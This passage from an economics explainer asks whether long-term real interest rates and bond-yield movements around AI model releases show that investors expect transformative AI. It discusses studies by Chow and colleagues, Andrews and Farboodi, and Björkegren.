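The two columns are nearly equal because fifteen years of 30% growth would make people so rich that the bond's payment would hardly matter to them. A 50% chance of either outcome therefore roughly halves the value of a 30-year bond today, which adds about 2.3 points to its yield. Unlike share prices, interest rates should rise in both cases, though they can't show whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

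Growth from AI may not raise interest rates if it brings valuable new goods, such as drugs that slow ageing. People may then want extra money just as much when they are rich, so they would keep saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) made a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth would also leave rates unchanged if people cared only about how much they had compared with their neighbours. Fear of extinction would raise rates in both cases.

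Historical evidence supports a link between growth and real interest rates, but it is limited. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates were higher when expected growth was higher. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, and both rates and growth fell over much of that time. If those two declines merely coincided, the many observations from that period could look like separate pieces of evidence for a link. There are also no data on how real rates respond to growth of 30% a year.

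### The rate in 2023 and the rate now

Chow and colleagues calculated how much various forecasts of transformative AI should raise the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI would cause human extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
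| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below the 2.8% their model gives with no chance of transformative AI. They concluded that either such AI was probably a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. They inferred from bond prices that investors thought it very unlikely to arrive within ten years and not especially likely within 30 to 50.

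The rate has since almost doubled. On August 20, 2026, the government sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at any such auction in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The yield had peaked higher, at 4.40%, between 1998 and 2001, when few of these bonds traded, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026).

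If fear or hope about AI explained the whole rise of about 1.4 points, investors would now see roughly a one-in-three chance that transformative AI makes a 30-year bond's payment nearly worthless:

1 − (1.016/1.0297)³⁰ ≈ 33%

That is probably far too high, because the rise in yields has other plausible causes. TipsWatch attributes the 2026 rise mostly to an inflation shock. Inflation needn't raise real yields directly, but it does raise them if investors expect the central bank to keep interest rates high. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not AI transforms the economy.

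Halperin still thought in March 2026 that investors were not expecting transformative AI soon. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%. But he drew a narrower conclusion in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), saying that such a rate rules out a strong expectation of 30% growth within a few years, while an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. The latest version of the academic paper, from June 2026, again finds that real rates rise with expected growth, according to the July 2026 update of Andrews and Farboodi (2025), *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

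### Would anyone profit from betting on it?

Interest rates may not reflect a belief if the people who hold it can't profit from acting on it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, an essay replying to Chow and colleagues, argues that this is true of transformative AI. Someone who expects it soon could bet that interest rates will rise. But if AI arrives before rates rise, the bettor will be dead or so rich that the winnings don't matter. The bet pays off only if millions of other savers come to expect transformative AI before it arrives. The essay compares interest rates to "a poll of upper middle class consumers".

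A reader of Chow and colleagues added that professional traders have no reason to research whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, because no client pays a fund to do so. A fund can instead earn money by finding out which company will grow.

Chow and colleagues had partly answered this in their original essay. Someone who expects transformative AI can borrow now and spend the money, for example on AI safety research, and this makes sense even if rates never rise. Suppose a person borrows $100 for 30 years at a real rate of 3% and has to repay $243. If the borrower sees a 63% chance that money will have stopped mattering by then, there is only a 37% chance that the repayment will be a sacrifice, so its expected cost is $90.

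People who expect AI to transform the economy have something to gain from acting on that belief, but this doesn't show that they could move interest rates. Lenders limit how much anyone can borrow without collateral. If a million people each spent an extra $50,000 this year, the total would be $50 billion, compared with the roughly $30 trillion the world saves each year. Rates could still rise without much spending or trading if bond owners generally came to expect transformative AI, because they would demand a higher yield. For that to happen, the belief would have to be common among people with large savings. Rates can therefore indicate what typical wealthy savers think, but they are weak evidence of what the best-informed people think.

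The objection is weaker for investors who expect AI to change a great deal but leave money and property intact. According to one comment on the essay, many investors who expect transformative AI soon bet on it by buying AI shares, because the returns are better than from betting against bonds. AI shares have done better so far. Chow and colleagues calculated that a fund designed to gain three times what long-term government bonds lose would return 162% if rates rose by 3 percentage points. Nvidia was worth about $400 billion when they wrote, and its value had risen more than thirteenfold by August 2026. If informed believers buy chip shares instead of betting against bonds, share prices will reflect their views first, even though those prices are hard to interpret.

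### Bond yields around 30 model releases

The level of interest rates depends on inflation, government borrowing and much else, so Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Sixteen of the dates were in 2025, so many of the periods around them overlap. To separate the effects of releases that were close together, they used a regression that assumes those effects add up.

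Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) for some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some of the news may have leaked, since outside experts often test models early. For instance, the evaluation group METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

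Andrews and Farboodi sorted good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. One question asks when a single AI system will first pass a set of demanding tests, including a long conversation in which it has to pass for human and a test of general robotic ability. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 of the releases, and to a later date around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the releases where the forecast moved earlier.

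They used two main tests to check whether chance could explain the falls in yields. In a permutation test, they replaced the release dates with random trading days from the same years, repeated the calculation 5,000 times and counted how often the random dates produced a change as extreme as the real one. In a time-shift test, they kept the real release dates but slid the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test remains valid if laboratories time their releases in response to each other, but it has to leave out the latest releases. The table shows the probability of such a large change in yields if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

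| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Time shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Time shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Permutation | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Time shift | 100% | 100% |

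The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and much weaker for the longer one. A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but a rank correlation tests that directly. Over the shorter period, the more a release brought the Metaculus forecast forward, the more yields tended to fall, with a correlation of 0.61 for 10-year TIPS. Over the longer period, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

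The falls in yields around good-news releases also remain when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any one release, and when they allow for surprising economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of releases makes the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. Yields on safe corporate bonds fell too. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear reaction, although the study of AI use described earlier found that the shares most exposed to AI did better than the least exposed ones around frontier releases.

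### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Under the simple theory, a release should raise yields rather than lower them if it brings transformative AI closer, because investors should then expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

According to the interest-rate formula, the falls mean that investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered long-run real rates by 0.098 points. That corresponds to a fall of 0.098/2 = 0.049 points in expected annual growth if γ is 2, or to a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an outcome that makes bonds worthless, whether through extinction or extreme abundance.

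More uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but the effect should be larger for longer bonds, because uncertainty about a growth rate compounds over time. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this pattern. They also found that long-maturity government bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones (TIPS) of the same maturity. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability can't fully explain the price movements.

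Added up over 30 releases, these changes are hard to believe. Either expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally have, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. In the second case, the chance must have been at least 2.93% a year in November 2022, which comes to 59% over 30 years. But Chow and colleagues had concluded from the level of interest rates at that time that investors did not think an extreme outcome was that likely.

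The formula treats everyone as one average person, and three rival explanations drop that assumption or the assumption that government bonds are perfectly safe.

AI could make the economy grow faster and still leave many bondholders poorer, if the gains go to shareholders and the bondholders' wages fall. A worker who expects to consume a fifth less in 20 years expects their consumption to shrink by 1.1% a year. With ρ at 1%, γ at 2 and no uncertainty, that worker would accept a real interest rate of about −1.2%. Caleb Maresca has built a model of this kind in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

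Chow and colleagues had argued in 2023 that inequality would only dampen the rise in rates. They thought prices depend most on the people with the most money, who would save less if they expected to become extremely rich. The answer therefore depends on who is buying bonds at the margin, and small changes in a model can reverse it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) used an earlier model in which each household's share of the automated labour depended on its wealth when AI arrived. One-year interest rates in that model rose to between 10% and 16%.

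Shareholders may **save more** when good news about AI makes them richer, as in Caballero's model of the AI boom. If they put some of the gain into bonds, bond prices rise and yields fall. This explanation doesn't require anyone to become poorer. But the news would make investors richer by raising share prices, and neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia clearly rose around these releases, so the explanation fits the evidence poorly.

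Faster growth would bring in more tax and make the US government less likely to default or to inflate its debt away, so investors would accept a lower yield without changing their view of their own future. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened around the good-news releases, and it didn't. Corporate borrowers may have become safer at the same time, which would hide the effect.

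None of the three explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Forecasts on a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the 13 releases that pushed the other forecast later, and by 1.3 points around the other 17.

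Similar results have led to opposite conclusions. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered only AI releases from 2023 and 2024. When it appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because otherwise a new chatbot should not move government bond yields. This conclusion requires only that yields react to releases, so it leaves open whether investors expect faster growth, slower growth or a different division of the gains.

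### Yields moved the other way for open-weight models

The 30 releases were all closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Over the 15 trading days either side of a release, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points for the median closed model and rose by about 10 for the median open one. The effect across both kinds together was close to zero.

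If open releases push yields back up, investors' beliefs about growth or extinction need not have changed much overall, which removes much of the problem with the implausibly large total. But the result is then harder to explain as a reaction to AI progress, because open and closed models use similar technology and the Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release.

Unequal gains could explain the difference. A better closed model could bring profits to its owner, while a better open model lets any company use AI cheaply and may spread the gains more widely. Bondholders might then expect to become poorer after a closed release and richer after an open one. Open models could also lead more companies to borrow money for their own computers, which would raise yields even if expected living standards didn't change. Björkegren's data can't distinguish between these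 explanations.

The evidence is stronger for a difference between open and closed releases than for a rise around open releases alone, which in some tests is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. No single release produces the pattern, and it also appears over shorter periods and in corporate bonds. It is weaker in TIPS, so part of the movement in ordinary bonds may reflect expected inflation. Whether a model's weights were open mattered more than how capable it was, how close it was to the frontier or whether a Chinese laboratory made it.

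Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, the main comparison in the other study. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

The two studies use mostly the same data but disagree about which kind of release matters. Releases also fall close together, so the estimates depend on the assumption that their effects add up. For example, Google and OpenAI both put out closed releases in the 15 trading days after DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Releases from 2026, including Kimi K3, offer a better test because neither study used them to find its pattern.
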